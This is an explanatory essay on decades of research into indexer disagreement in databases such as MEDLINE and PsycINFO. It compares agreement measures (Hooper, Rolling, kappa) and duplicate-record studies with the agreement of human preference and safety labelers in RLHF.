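# What decades of indexer disagreement research imply for human preference labels

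## What indexers and preference labelers do

Subject indexers read a document and give it index terms, which are words or phrases that name its topics, so that people searching for those topics can find it. Since the 1950s, librarians and information scientists have measured how often trained indexers give the same document the same terms. Most published figures are between 10 and 60 percent. Companies that build AI chatbots now collect very large numbers of related judgments by paying people, known as labelers, to read what a model has written and record which of two responses is better, or whether a response is harmful. Labelers disagree too, and how much AI developers can learn from the indexing studies depends first on how much the two jobs have in common.

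### One article through MEDLINE

MEDLINE is the US National Library of Medicine's database of journal articles, and for decades people did all of its indexing. Charen's guide for the library's indexers, *Indexing Practice and Philosophy* (1986), includes the finished record of a five-page paper titled "Latency of the acoustic reflex in eighth-nerve tumor". The acoustic reflex is the tightening of a small muscle in the middle ear in response to a loud sound, and its latency is the delay before it starts. The eighth cranial nerve carries hearing and balance signals to the brain.

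A card inside the cover of each journal issue gave the issue's priority and the level of detail for indexing it. In Charen's account, the indexer read the title and every word down to the author's statement of purpose, then read the section headers, scanned the paragraphs while adding subject headings, read every word of the conclusion, and checked the abstract for anything missed. The usual pace was four articles an hour. Charen thought that an indexer who had not grasped the point of an article within 10 minutes would index it no better after 30 or 40.

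While reading, the indexer had to decide what the article was about. Indexers who followed the National Library of Medicine's *The Indexing Process* kept the subjects that the author discussed and left out passing mentions, implications and suggested future applications. They had to judge how many sentences turned a mention into a discussion.

Indexers then had to translate the topics into terms from Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a controlled vocabulary, or fixed list of permitted index terms. Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman (2017), in *12 years on*, counted 27,455 main headings in the 2015 list, along with 83 subheadings that narrow a heading to one aspect. For example, *Lung/abnormalities* marks an article that is more about abnormalities of the lung than about the lung itself. For the reflex paper, the indexer chose three main headings. The eighth-nerve tumor became NEUROMA, ACOUSTIC,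 with a subheading for disturbed function; the reflex became REFLEX, ACOUSTIC; and latency became REACTION TIME. The indexer put asterisks on the tumor and reflex headings to mark them as the points of the article, but not on REACTION TIME.

The rest of the record consisted of check tags: ADULT, MIDDLE AGE, HUMAN, MALE, FEMALE and a tag for government research funding. Check tags are headings that an indexer must consider for every article, mainly those for species, sex and age group. According to DeCS's *MeSH Class 3 descriptors*, the name comes from the boxes that indexers once ticked on preprinted forms. Check tags leave far less to judgment than main headings do. Under the National Library of Medicine's *Principles of MEDLINE Subject Indexing* (2006), a bare mention is usually enough for a check tag, so the ordinary rule about discussion does not apply. Under the library's *Check Tags*,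 a study of people aged 7 to 79 gets every age tag from CHILD to AGED, and an indexer must never guess an age that the article omits. Any article with the heading PROSTATE must also carry MALE, even though the heading already implies it.

Indexers had on-screen help with the main headings. The National Library of Medicine's *online indexing practices* describes a system, running since 1984, that let an indexer call up a term's scope note (a short definition showing when the term applies), indexing instructions and permitted subheadings. The software rejected misspelled headings and invalid combinations, but it could not reject a valid heading that was badly chosen.

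House policy also set exhaustivity, meaning how many of a document's topics get terms. The National Library of Medicine's *Indexing an article* gave 10 to 12 terms as the norm. Under the policy in *Depth & Non-Depth Indexing*, indexers generally covered letters, editorials, news items and reviews in less detail. Indexers had to use the most specific heading available, so a paper on the lung went under LUNG, not RESPIRATORY SYSTEM.

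Sometimes no heading on the list fitted. The National Library of Medicine's *Introduction to Indexing* gives the example of Van der Woude syndrome, an inherited condition that causes cleft lip or palate. MeSH did not then contain it, so the indexer had to find the closest heading or headings, perhaps using a medical dictionary. Two careful indexers could choose different ones.

### One comparison and one safety decision

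Preference labels are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a basic pipeline with three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. Finally, they train the language model further to produce responses that score well.

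Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish, and prints two poems. One opens with "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and the other with "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". If the user had also asked for every sentence to start with the letter g, a program could pick the winner, and developers do make some of their preference data that way. Without that rule, the request doesn't determine which poem is better, so somebody has to decide, and Lambert prefers the first.

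A labeler records the decision on a scale. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, the labeler held a conversation with the model and chose between two answers on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so ties were impossible. Other interfaces use five points with a tie in the middle. But before training, developers commonly reduce the rating to which response won, so a strong preference based on accuracy and a slight one based on tone look the same in the training data.

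The reward model learns from many such facts. In the usual set-up, the Bradley-Terry model, each response gets a score $r$, and the predicted chance that a labeler prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two poems have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring poem's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score poems that no labeler has read. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the language model more likely to write the kinds that score high.

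Labelers, like indexers, follow written instructions. The developer and the company supplying the labelers agree on these instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. In his example of a smaller contract, the developer pays about $500,000 for six weekly batches of data. Both sides use the early weeks to narrow the goals and the method, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

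Safety labeling starts from a written policy that sets out what the developer does not allow, in categories such as violence, self-harm or weapons. Suppose a user writes that a toddler has swallowed some painkillers and asks how many would be dangerous, and the model gives a number. A labeler applying the policy might put this information about overdoses under self-harm, or under unsafe medical advice if the policy has that category. Or the labeler might decide that a frightened parent needs this answer and mark it harmless. The labeler records a verdict and perhaps a category, but not any doubts about the decision. Developers can use these labels to train a filter, to teach a chatbot when to refuse, or to test a finished system.

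### Likenesses and differences

The three tasks share a skeleton.

| | MEDLINE indexing | Preference label | Safety label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Trained indexer | Labeler, or a chatbot's own user | Labeler |
| Item | One article | A prompt and two or more responses | A prompt, a response, or both |
| Rule book | MeSH, its scope notes and the indexing manual | The buyer's instructions | The developer's policy |
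| Forced simplification | About a dozen permitted terms | One choice | A verdict and perhaps a category |
| Answer key | None for main headings; close to one for check tags | None, unless a program can check the response | None for borderline items |

Researchers in both fields study agreement because they have no answer key to check a person's work against. Instead, they give the same item to two people and compare the results.

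Checking an indexer's terms may not show whether they are correct, because theorists disagree about whether a document's subjects lie in the document or depend on who will be searching, as Hjørland (2018) shows in *Indexing*. Bella Hass Weinberg wrote of distilling a document's essence. F. W. Lancaster's rule was to include every topic that the document treats substantively and that is known to interest the service's users. An indexer who follows Weinberg and one who follows Lancaster could give a paper different terms without either making a mistake. Preference labels are inherently loose in a similar way. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative shown, and that every response on offer may be wrong.

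Indexers choose from far more options than preference labelers do. If two indexers each picked ten terms at random from 27,455 headings, they would share a term about once in every 275 articles. Two labelers who tossed coins to choose between response A and response B would agree half the time. Agreement of 50 percent is therefore far above chance for indexers but no better than guessing for labelers making a two-way choice. Indexers can also partly agree, for example by sharing six terms out of ten, whereas two labelers making a single two-way choice either agree or disagree.

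Index terms and preference labels are also used differently. A single index term can affect a search on its own, so someone who searches MEDLINE by the heading REACTION TIME finds the reflex paper because one indexer added that heading. Preference labels affect a reward model only in aggregate, and one odd choice among many thousands barely changes it. But habits that labelers share can pass into the finished model, and Lambert lists several, including a taste for long answers, certain formatting and flattery. The difference between index terms and training labels has recently become less clear, because the library trained its current indexing software on millions of MEDLINE records from 2007 to 2022, using the indexers' past decisions as labels.

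Indexers and preference labelers are also different kinds of workers, though many indexers were not salaried staff. Charen counted 7 indexers and 18 revisers on the National Library of Medicine's staff in 1986, against 31 contract indexers and 20 abroad, and Mork and colleagues report that the contract indexers were paid by the article. The indexers had their preparation in common. By 2008 the library required at least a bachelor's degree in a biomedical science. Its *How are new indexers trained?* lists a two-week course, one-on-one work with a reviser and about a year of continuous review.

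Labelers are harder to describe. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, according to Lambert, and some applications also collect preferences from users during everyday use. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that the makers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting labelers' backgrounds and training after 2022. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling whether low agreement in such data comes from hard questions or badly prepared labelers.

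Perhaps the deepest difference is that indexers describe documents, while preference labelers judge how good responses are. Charen wrote that "An Indexer reports: he does not evaluate", and *The Indexing Process* forbids indexers to correct bad science. A paper with a worthless method gets the same headings as a sound one on the same topic. The distinction isn't absolute, though, since an indexer who awards an asterisk is judging importance, and Lancaster's rule brings in the interests of users. Safety labeling involves both description and evaluation, because naming the category of a response is mostly descriptive, but calling it harmful is a judgment.

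### What people still label

Much of the feedback that trains language models now comes from other models. In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course, Lambert calls AI feedback the default and estimates that it costs less than a cent per prompt, while a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more. He also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but not very biased, and AI labels are the reverse.

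Developers still use human preference labels. Lambert writes that academic studies find AI-made preference data performs comparably to human data, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. He also sees people as essential for creating benchmarks, for establishing the correct labels used to check AI judges, and for tasks at the edge of what models can do. In some recent work he cites, people label the hard items and a model labels most of the rest. This is one researcher's account of an industry that publishes little about its data, so the proportions of human and AI labels are uncertain.

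Less is public about safety labels. People have a role in safety labeling too, because a test set of harmful and harmless responses needs trustworthy labels as much as any other benchmark does. Xu and colleagues add a reason specific to safety: what counts as harm depends on social context, so developers need to know how people's judgments vary. They cite a 2023 project that recruited a wide range of labelers for that purpose.

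According to the National Library of Medicine, software has indexed every journal in MEDLINE since April 2022. Human indexers review random samples and selected groups of records, including those on genes and proteins, those on clinical trials, and known ambiguous cases.

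## How agreement is measured

Suppose two indexers read the same article. One assigns 8 terms, the other assigns 10, and they have 6 terms in common. Their agreement is either 50 or 67 percent, depending on which of two standard formulas a researcher uses.

### Hooper's measure and Rolling's measure

Hooper's measure, which Robert Hooper published in 1965, divides the shared terms by all the distinct terms that either indexer used. If one indexer assigns $a$ terms, the other assigns $b$, and they share $c$, then

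$$H = \frac{c}{a + b - c}$$

Subtracting $c$ keeps the shared terms from counting twice. In the example, $H = 6/(8 + 10 - 6) = 6/12$, or 50 percent. *Johdonmukaisuuden laskeminen tiedon tallennuksen ja haun tutkimuksessa* (Iivonen, 1993), a Finnish article on calculating consistency, traces the method to Dorothy Rodgers in 1961. *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency* (Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva, 2011) reports that most studies of pairs of indexers use this method.

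Rolling's measure, from 1981, divides twice the shared terms by the sum of the two indexers' term counts:

$$R = \frac{2c}{a + b}$$

The same two indexers now score 12/18, or 67 percent. Because both formulas use the same three counts, one score determines the other. Rearranging Hooper's formula gives $a + b = c(1 + H)/H$, and putting that into Rolling's gives

$$R = \frac{2H}{1 + H}$$

Rolling's measure is always higher than Hooper's, except at 0 and 100 percent, where they are equal. The gap is widest, at about 17 points, when Hooper's measure is near 41 percent, well inside the range that most studies report. *Human-competitive automatic topic indexing* (Medelyan, 2009) says that the choice between the two seems to come down to the researcher's personal preference.

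Medelyan shows that Rolling's measure is the same as the F-measure, which computer scientists use. In the first indexer's list, 75 percent of the 8 terms also appear in the second indexer's list, and 60 percent of the second indexer's 10 terms appear in the first's. When a program produces one of the lists, computer scientists call these percentages precision and recall, and the F-measure is a kind of average of the two. Readers can therefore compare results from tests of indexing software with results from studies of human indexers.

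The conversion from Hooper's measure to Rolling's is exact for one pair of indexers but not for an average over many pairs. Iivonen gives an example in which four people indexed a book about labor disputes at a Finnish company's mills. Of the six possible pairs, one scored 33 percent on Hooper's measure, another scored 60 percent, and the other four had no terms in common. The average is 15.6 percent, which the formula converts to 27 percent, but calculating Rolling's measure for each pair and then averaging gives 21 percent. Converting an average overstates Rolling's figure whenever the pairs' scores differ, so converted figures for whole studies are approximate.

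Hooper's measure counts a difference in exhaustivity as disagreement, even when two indexers do not contradict each other. In the pair that scored 60 percent, one indexer used three terms, and the other used the same three plus two more. An average over pairs is also sensitive to one unusual indexer. The fourth indexer shared no terms with the others, and without that indexer the average would have been 31 percent.

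### What counts as a match

Iivonen's four indexers, who all indexed the same book, agreed more than those figures suggest. Between them they used the Finnish terms for labor disputes, industrial action (a kind of labor dispute) and strikes (a kind of industrial action). Two of them wrote "paper industry" where another wrote "wood-processing industry". When Iivonen counted each of these groups as one concept, the average on Hooper's measure rose from 15.6 to 45 percent. The result also depends on the formula. One that Rolling proposed for groups counts only the terms that everybody chose, and gives zero for the four lists of terms. Another formula divides the shared terms by each indexer's own total, and gives 60 percent for the concepts.

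Researchers have to decide how close two terms must be to count as a match. *A Study of Indexing Consistency Between Library of Congress and British Library* (Tonta, 1991) compared the subject headings the two libraries gave to 82 titles. The average on Hooper's measure was 16 percent for exact matches and 36 percent for partial ones. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva gave half a point when one term was a narrower version of the other, such as "librarians" and "reference librarians". In one of their examples, one indexer used three terms and the other used four. They shared "librarianship" exactly and earned half a point for "biomedical journals" against "scientific journals", so their agreement was 1.5/(3 + 4 − 1.5), or 27 percent, compared with 17 percent under exact matching.

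Iivonen defends exact matching, harsh as it looks, on the ground that many search systems treat terms differing by a single character as different terms. Medelyan accepts that counting concepts better shows whether indexers agree on what a document is about. But a person who searches under one term will usually miss a document filed under a related one, so agreement on concepts is a weaker guide to how well searches will work. The right measure depends on what the researcher wants to know. The same problem comes up when one medical coder assigns three disease codes to a patient's record and another assigns one. Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, suggests comparing only the main diagnosis, or counting two codes as agreeing if they fall in the same group.

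Zunde and Dexter (1969), in *Indexing consistency and quality*, proposed a measure that gives more credit for agreement on important terms than on minor ones. It uses fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership, and bases a term's importance on how many indexers chose it. A term chosen by all four indexers counts four times as much as a term chosen by one. Medelyan objects that this weighting is unnecessary with three or more indexers, because averaging over pairs already favors popular terms. Among four indexers, a term that all of them use matches in all six pairs, while a term that two of them use matches in only one. Popularity is also an imperfect measure of importance, since an indexer who alone notices a paper's main point gets little credit for it.

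Medelyan and Witten (2006), in *Measuring inter-indexer consistency using a thesaurus*, used the thesaurus itself to determine how close terms are. They represented each indexer's terms as a vector (a list of numbers) and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With exact matches only, the cosine is $c/\sqrt{ab}$. For the indexers with 8 and 10 terms this is 67 percent, almost the same as Rolling's measure. An unmatched term gets a value between 0 and 1 if the thesaurus links it to one of the other indexer's terms. If the thesaurus links one of the first indexer's unmatched terms to one of the second's, and the link adds a value of 0.5 to each vector, the cosine rises to 76 percent. With this method a person doesn't have to judge which terms are close, but somebody still has to set the value of a link. According to Medelyan, other researchers had not generally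 adopted the method by 2009.

### Two-way choices and chance

Two-way preference labels either match or differ, so researchers don't have to decide how to count partial matches. Raw pairwise agreement is the share of items on which two labelers chose the same response. With more than two labelers, researchers calculate the share of labeler pairs that agree on each item, then average those shares across all items. *Asian hate speech detection on Twitter during COVID-19* describes this method for tweets. If five labelers split four to one, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so pairwise agreement on that item is 60 percent, even though 80 percent of the labelers chose the same response.

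Cohen's kappa, the best-known form of chance-corrected agreement, removes the part of raw agreement that labelers could reach by guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can be used with several labelers and when some labels are missing.

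If a label is balanced, meaning that each labeler picks A half the time and B half the time, chance agreement is the same 50 percent as for coin tosses (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). Raw agreement of 73 percent then gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.73 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.46$$

The labelers' agreement was 46 percent of the way from the level expected from coin tosses to perfect agreement. Preference labels usually split close to evenly between the first and second response if the developer shuffles the order.

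Safety labels often aren't balanced, because most of the responses that labelers see may be harmless. If two labelers each mark 90 percent of responses harmless without reading them, they will agree on 82 percent of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but their kappa will be zero. *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection* reports a similar result from experts checking health websites against a code of conduct. On whether a site justified its claims, raw agreement was 74 percent and kappa was 0.46. On another criterion, raw agreement was almost 80 percent, yet kappa was −0.11, slightly worse than chance, because one answer was far more common than the other. The researchers concluded that kappa was the wrong statistic for that criterion.

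A low kappa can correctly indicate that the experts hardly ever agreed on the rare answer, but any kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer was. *The Kappa Statistic* (Di Eugenio and Glass) notes that kappa also depends on bias, meaning a difference between labelers in how often they use each category.

### Two ways to reach 73 percent

Even on a balanced label, very different data can produce 73 percent agreement. Suppose first that every item is moderately hard, and that on each one a share $p$ of all possible labelers prefers one response and the rest prefer the other. Two labelers drawn at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1 - p)^2$, which equals 0.73 when every item splits about 84 to 16.

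Suppose labelers are unanimous on 46 percent of the items and toss a coin on the other 54 percent. They agree on all of the first group and half of the second, so the agreement rate is again 73 percent (46 + 27).

In the first dataset, each item has a clear majority view, which a vote among five labelers would find about 97 percent of the time. In the second, a vote adds nothing on the unanimous items and produces an arbitrary winner on the rest. A developer would do better there to identify those remaining items and drop them, or train the reward model to give both responses about the same score.

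With two labels per item, the datasets look identical. Each item shows either agreement or disagreement, and the proportions are 73 and 27 percent in both cases. A single disagreement could come from an item that splits 84 to 16 or from a coin flip. More labels show how each item splits:

| Labels per item | Result | Every item splits 84 to 16 | 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both agree | 73% | 73% |
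| 3 | All three agree | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 4 | All four agree | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | Two against two | 11% | 20% |
| 10 | All ten agree | 17% | 46% |
| 10 | Five against five | 1% | 13% |

Three labels are no better than two for telling the two datasets apart. When the order of the responses is random, the chance that three labelers all agree depends only on the average pairwise agreement, which is the same in both datasets. A difference appears at four labels and is obvious by ten.

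Even with several labels per item, a researcher can't tell why 16 percent of labelers might dissent. The dissenters could be different people on each item who make occasional mistakes, or the same people each time who consistently prefer something the majority dislikes. To find out, the researcher has to track individual labelers across items or ask them to judge the same item again. Iivonen notes that indexing researchers who used the second method to measure self-consistency waited one or two months between judgments, so that the indexers would be less likely to remember their first answers.

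### What can be compared

Whether preference labelers agree more than indexers depends on how agreement is calculated, so a score of 48 percent on Hooper's measure in an indexing study can't be directly compared with raw agreement of 73 percent in a preference dataset. The first figure is about the level for main headings in MEDLINE, and the second is within the range that AI developers have published.

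The two indexers with 8 and 10 terms scored 50 percent on Hooper's measure. Their kappa can be calculated by treating each of the 27,455 MeSH headings as a yes-or-no decision. Both said yes to 6 headings, both said no to 27,443, and they differed on 6. This gives a kappa of 0.67, the same as their score on Rolling's measure. Medelyan cites a 2005 paper by Hripcsak and Rothschild for the general rule that kappa approaches the F-measure when the vocabulary is large. By kappa, the indexers seem to agree more than the preference labelers, who scored 0.46.

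That comparison is also unfair, because the correction treats all 27,455 headings as candidates, and nobody indexing a paper on hearing seriously considers most of them. If only 20 headings were plausible for the article, the indexers would both have rejected 8 of them, and their kappa would be 0.40. The labelers would then be ahead again, with the same terms and labels as before. Since no one knows how many headings an indexer considers, no correction can settle which group agrees more.

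Indexing studies are hard to compare even with one another. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva list differences in the measure, the indexers' experience, the kind of material and the sample size. One study used 3 abstracts and another used 3,307 books. In some studies the indexers knew that researchers would examine their work, while in others researchers found duplicate records afterwards. Iivonen also thinks that figures from studies using different measures can't be compared directly, but argues that the main trends are still visible.

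The safest comparisons are between conditions within one study. If two similar groups index the same documents with different vocabularies, and the researcher scores both groups the same way, a difference in agreement probably comes from the vocabularies. The size of the difference still depends on the formula. A rise from 10 to 20 percent on Hooper's measure is a rise from 18 to 33 percent on Rolling's, but a rise from 80 to 90 percent on Hooper's is only a rise from 89 to 95 percent on Rolling's. The direction is the same on both measures for a single pair of indexers, but it could in principle reverse for group averages if agreement varied much more among the pairs in one group than in the other.

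The direction of an effect can also be compared between indexing and preference labeling. If scope notes raised agreement among indexers and rubrics (written lists of criteria for judging a response) raised it among labelers, each result would make the other more believable, even though a ten-point rise on Hooper's measure is not equivalent to a ten-point rise in raw agreement.

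## Documents indexed twice in working databases

Database staff occasionally index the same document twice by mistake. The two records show how far indexers agree in ordinary work, because neither indexer knew that anyone would compare them. In a planned test the indexers do know, and people may behave differently when they know a researcher is watching (the Hawthorne effect). But researchers who rely on accidental duplicates can't choose the documents or the indexers, or change one condition while holding the others constant, so they can measure disagreement much better than they can explain it.

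### MEDLINE's duplicates

Funk and Reid (1983), in *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, compared the two records for each of 760 articles, from 42 journal issues, that had been indexed twice for MEDLINE. Mork and colleagues report that agreement on Hooper's measure was 74.7 percent for check tags, 56.6 percent for place names, 48.2 percent for the remaining main headings and 55.4 percent for all of these together. If two indexers each assign ten main headings, a score of 48.2 percent means they share six or seven.

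The figure for check tags looks low for headings that leave so little to judgment, but small lapses by each indexer add up. Suppose that every difference was an omission, and that each indexer independently overlooked a share $m$ of the tags that belonged on an article. Both indexers then record a given tag with probability $(1-m)^2$, and at least one of them does with probability $1-m^2$, so Hooper's measure is roughly

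$$H = \frac{(1-m)^2}{1-m^2} = \frac{1-m}{1+m}$$

This equals 74.7 percent when $m$ is about 14 percent, or one tag in seven. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the library's human indexers did better than that on randomized controlled trials, missing only about 3 percent of the articles that reported them. For main headings, the same formula would require each indexer to overlook 35 percent. Trained staff are unlikely to forget that much, so a good part of the disagreement probably came from different judgments about what the article discussed and which heading fitted it.

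Funk and Reid found that indexers agreed more on central concepts than on peripheral points. In the paper on the acoustic reflex, a second indexer would be more likely to repeat the heading for the tumor than REACTION TIME, which had no asterisk. Adding subheadings lowered agreement, since a combination of heading and subheading matches only if both parts do. For example, *Lung/abnormalities* and *Lung/pathology* share a heading but don't match as combinations. Agreement on subheadings was higher when Funk and Reid let them "float", counting a subheading as a match whatever main heading it was attached to.

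MeSH divides its headings into lettered categories. Articles indexed with high consistency had more terms than expected from categories A (anatomy), B (organisms) and D (chemicals and drugs). Articles indexed with low consistency had more terms than expected from E (analytical, diagnostic and therapeutic techniques, and equipment), F (psychiatry and psychology), H and N (health care). Category H is now called disciplines and occupations, though the library has reorganized it since 1983.

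Most terms in the high-consistency categories name things with fairly clear boundaries, such as a bone, a species or a compound, but the duplicates don't establish that clear boundaries caused the agreement. Funk and Reid counted which terms appeared in the high-scoring articles, not how often indexers agreed on those terms. An article full of anatomy and chemistry may also be a routine laboratory report with one obvious point. Category B is further complicated because it includes many of the check tags, such as those for rats and rabbits.

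Neither an article's language or length nor its journal's indexing priority affected consistency. The result for length is a little surprising, because a longer article offers more topics to choose from. *A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification* (Golub, Soergel and colleagues, 2016) reports that Lancaster listed length among the possible causes of inconsistency. Perhaps the library's norms for the number of terms kept the lists for long articles from growing. The findings on language and priority are weaker than a sample of 760 articles suggests. If one indexer usually worked through a whole issue, the sample contains at most 42 pairs of people, with about 18 articles each. Priority is set for the whole journal, and language is often the same throughout a journal, so a modest effect of either could easily go unnoticed among 42 issues.

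MEDLINE also offered favorable conditions for agreement. Funk and Reid thought it probably represented the state of the art in manual indexing, which they credited to its vocabulary, quality control and highly trained indexers. Revisers checked the indexers' work, so the finished records may agree more than the first drafts did.

Mork and colleagues collected three earlier sets of MEDLINE agreement figures, all on Hooper's measure, as a benchmark for indexing software. Lancaster (1968), in *Evaluation of the MEDLARS demand search service*, studied the computer system that preceded MEDLINE and found 46.1 percent agreement for all headings, including check tags. Lawrence Leonard's 1975 test gave 48.2 percent on the same basis. Marcetich and Schuyler's 1981 figures, which exclude check tags, were 39 percent for manual indexing and 43 percent in a computer condition.

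Lancaster's and Leonard's indexers knew that somebody would examine their work, yet their consistency scores were seven to nine points lower than those of Funk and Reid's indexers, who did not know. The comparison is rough, since Lancaster used only 16 articles and three indexers, and Funk and Reid's duplicates benefited from the library's quality control, but it gives no sign that being watched raised agreement. Indexers who know they are being watched might add more terms to be thorough, and so agree less.

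Later researchers have added little. *MeSH indexing based on automatically generated summaries* (2013) had no figures on human agreement for its own 1,413 articles and cited Funk and Reid instead. Smalheiser and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no published consistency figures for the library's indexing, overlooking Funk and Reid's 1983 study. MEDLINE is unlikely to accumulate new pairs of independent human records now that software indexes every journal.

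### Records that match completely or not at all

Leininger's *Interindexer consistency in PsychINFO* (2000) used 60 records that staff at PsycINFO, a psychology database, had accidentally indexed twice between 1996 and 1998. Agreement on Hooper's measure was 66 percent for check tags and 49 percent overall. Both figures are within nine percentage points of the corresponding MEDLINE figures, and agreement was again much higher for check tags.

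Agreement on central topics differs between the two databases. PsycINFO's indexers mark some terms as major, much as MEDLINE's add asterisks. Agreement between two indexers' major terms was 43 percent, lower than for the indexing as a whole. This may be partly because two indexers can choose the same term but disagree on whether it is major. When Leininger compared one indexer's major terms with all of the other's terms, agreement rose to 49 percent. The sample of sixty records is also small enough for chance to matter. Still, the PsycINFO result weakens the assumption that indexers always agree most on a document's main points.

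PsycINFO records also carry a classification code, which places the document in a field of psychology. Agreement on these codes was 44.17 percent on Hooper's measure and 45.00 percent on Rolling's. Elsewhere in Leininger's results the two measures differ by 11 to 14 points, and they can be this close only if nearly every pair of records matched completely or not at all. If each record had one or two codes, a single set of outcomes fits both averages:

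- In 25 pairs, the codes were identical.
- In 3 pairs, one indexer used one code and the other used the same code plus a second.
- In 32 pairs, the indexers had no code in common.

*Indexing consistency in Information Science Abstracts* (Sievert and Andrews, 1991) reports a similar split among duplicate entries in that database. The indexing matched completely almost half the time and not at all almost half the time, so an average of around 50 percent would describe hardly any of the documents. Sievert and Andrews thought the database's rules might be responsible, because indexers had to give each document one main heading and one or two subheadings from a very small vocabulary. When each indexer chooses a single heading, Hooper's measure can only be 0 or 100 percent.

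Within this database, agreement seemed to fall as the number of terms per article rose. Agreement was highest for descriptors, which came from the small controlled vocabulary, and lowest for identifiers, which indexers could also take from natural language. These patterns fit the wider literature, where Golub and colleagues find two main influences on agreement: indexers agree less when they assign more terms and when they have more terms to choose from. But documents that need more terms may also be harder to index, and duplicates alone cannot separate the effect of the number of terms from the effect of difficulty.

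### Two organizations, one thesaurus

Many documents get two records on purpose, because two organizations index them separately for their own users. The indexers are again doing their ordinary work, and the samples can be larger. But the two organizations may have different indexing rules, which would account for some of the disagreement between their records.

Reich and Biever (1991), in *Indexing Consistency*, compared records from the US National Agricultural Library and the Commonwealth Agricultural Bureaux (CAB) for 185 articles from an agronomy journal and 51 from a journal of animal physiology and nutrition, all published in 1986. Both organizations chose their terms from the 48,000-term CAB Thesaurus, to which the American library had made some additions. Reich and Biever corrected spelling errors, converted British spellings to American ones, and removed the place names that only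 CAB's indexers included among their descriptors, so that these trivial differences would not count as disagreement.

Reich and Biever used the formula for Rolling's measure and found agreement of 24 percent for the agronomy articles and 45 percent for the animal nutrition articles. The equivalents on Hooper's measure are about 14 and 29 percent.

The number of matching terms was nearly the same in the two samples, at 2.2 per agronomy article and 2.6 per nutrition article. But the two organizations assigned more terms in total to the agronomy articles, an average of 8.8 and 9.8, compared with 5.9 and 5.7 for the nutrition articles. Most of the gap between 24 and 45 percent therefore comes from the extra, unmatched terms on the agronomy articles. Shared wording from titles may also have helped indexers agree on the nutrition articles. Almost half of the terms on those articles were identical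 to terms in the title, compared with less than a fifth of the terms on the agronomy articles.

Across both samples, the library assigned an average of 8.2 terms per article and CAB 8.9, but their counts for the same article seldom matched and sometimes differed widely. In one record, a CAB indexer used the collective term "rumen gases" where the library's indexer named the three gases that the paper discussed. In another, CAB listed five species of grass and the library gave the botanical family.

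Near-synonyms in the thesaurus caused more mismatches. One organization used "planting date" and the other "sowing date"; one used "crop density" and the other "plant density". The terms for plants in cold weather were especially inconsistent. CAB used "winter hardiness" where the library used "cold stress", and "cold resistance" where the library used "winter hardiness". Reich and Biever concluded that searchers often had to combine all the related terms, which lost the precision that the detailed vocabulary was supposed to provide.

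Some of the disagreement came from the indexers' instructions, since two indexers who each followed their instructions exactly could still produce different records. The library's policy, contrary to the instructions in the thesaurus, required scientific names for crops before harvest and common names afterwards. CAB's indexers first chose terms to suit the printed indexes and could then add others for online searching.

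Comparing two records also doesn't show which is better, or whether both are acceptable. *Automatic annotation of multilingual text collections with a conceptual thesaurus* describes a test in which professional indexers reviewed a mix of terms assigned earlier by people and terms from software, without knowing which were which. One reviewer accepted 78 percent of the human terms for English texts as at least rather good, and another accepted 87 percent for Spanish texts. By comparison, two MEDLINE indexers with lists of equal length and a score of 48 percent on Hooper's measure share about 65 percent of their main headings. The material and vocabularies differ, but indexers probably accept a fair number of terms they would not have chosen themselves.

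Tonta's low figure for exact matches between the Library of Congress and the British Library also comes from two organizations that used the same vocabulary, the Library of Congress Subject Headings. The titles were about library and information science, a field that catalogers should know well. But a heading in this vocabulary can be followed by several subdivisions, and a difference in any one of them prevents an exact match. This helps explain why agreement was much higher when Tonta counted partial matches.

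Middleton and Di'Orio (1985), in *A Comparison of Indexing Consistency and Coverage*, found less agreement than Reich and Biever did. They sampled references in the Australian Education Index and looked for them in two other databases. Agreement was 22 percent with ERIC, an American education database, and 18 percent with the Australian Public Affairs Information Service. Reich and Biever took their formula from this study, so the equivalents on Hooper's measure are about 12 and 10 percent. A public affairs service has different users from an education index, and the services may also have used different vocabularies, so these figures are weak evidence of how well two indexers would agree under the same rules.

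Iivonen (1990), in *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment*, also found low agreement among indexers from different organizations, and argued that this disagreement affects how useful centralized indexing services and union catalogs (joint catalogs of several libraries) can be.

### The range of published figures

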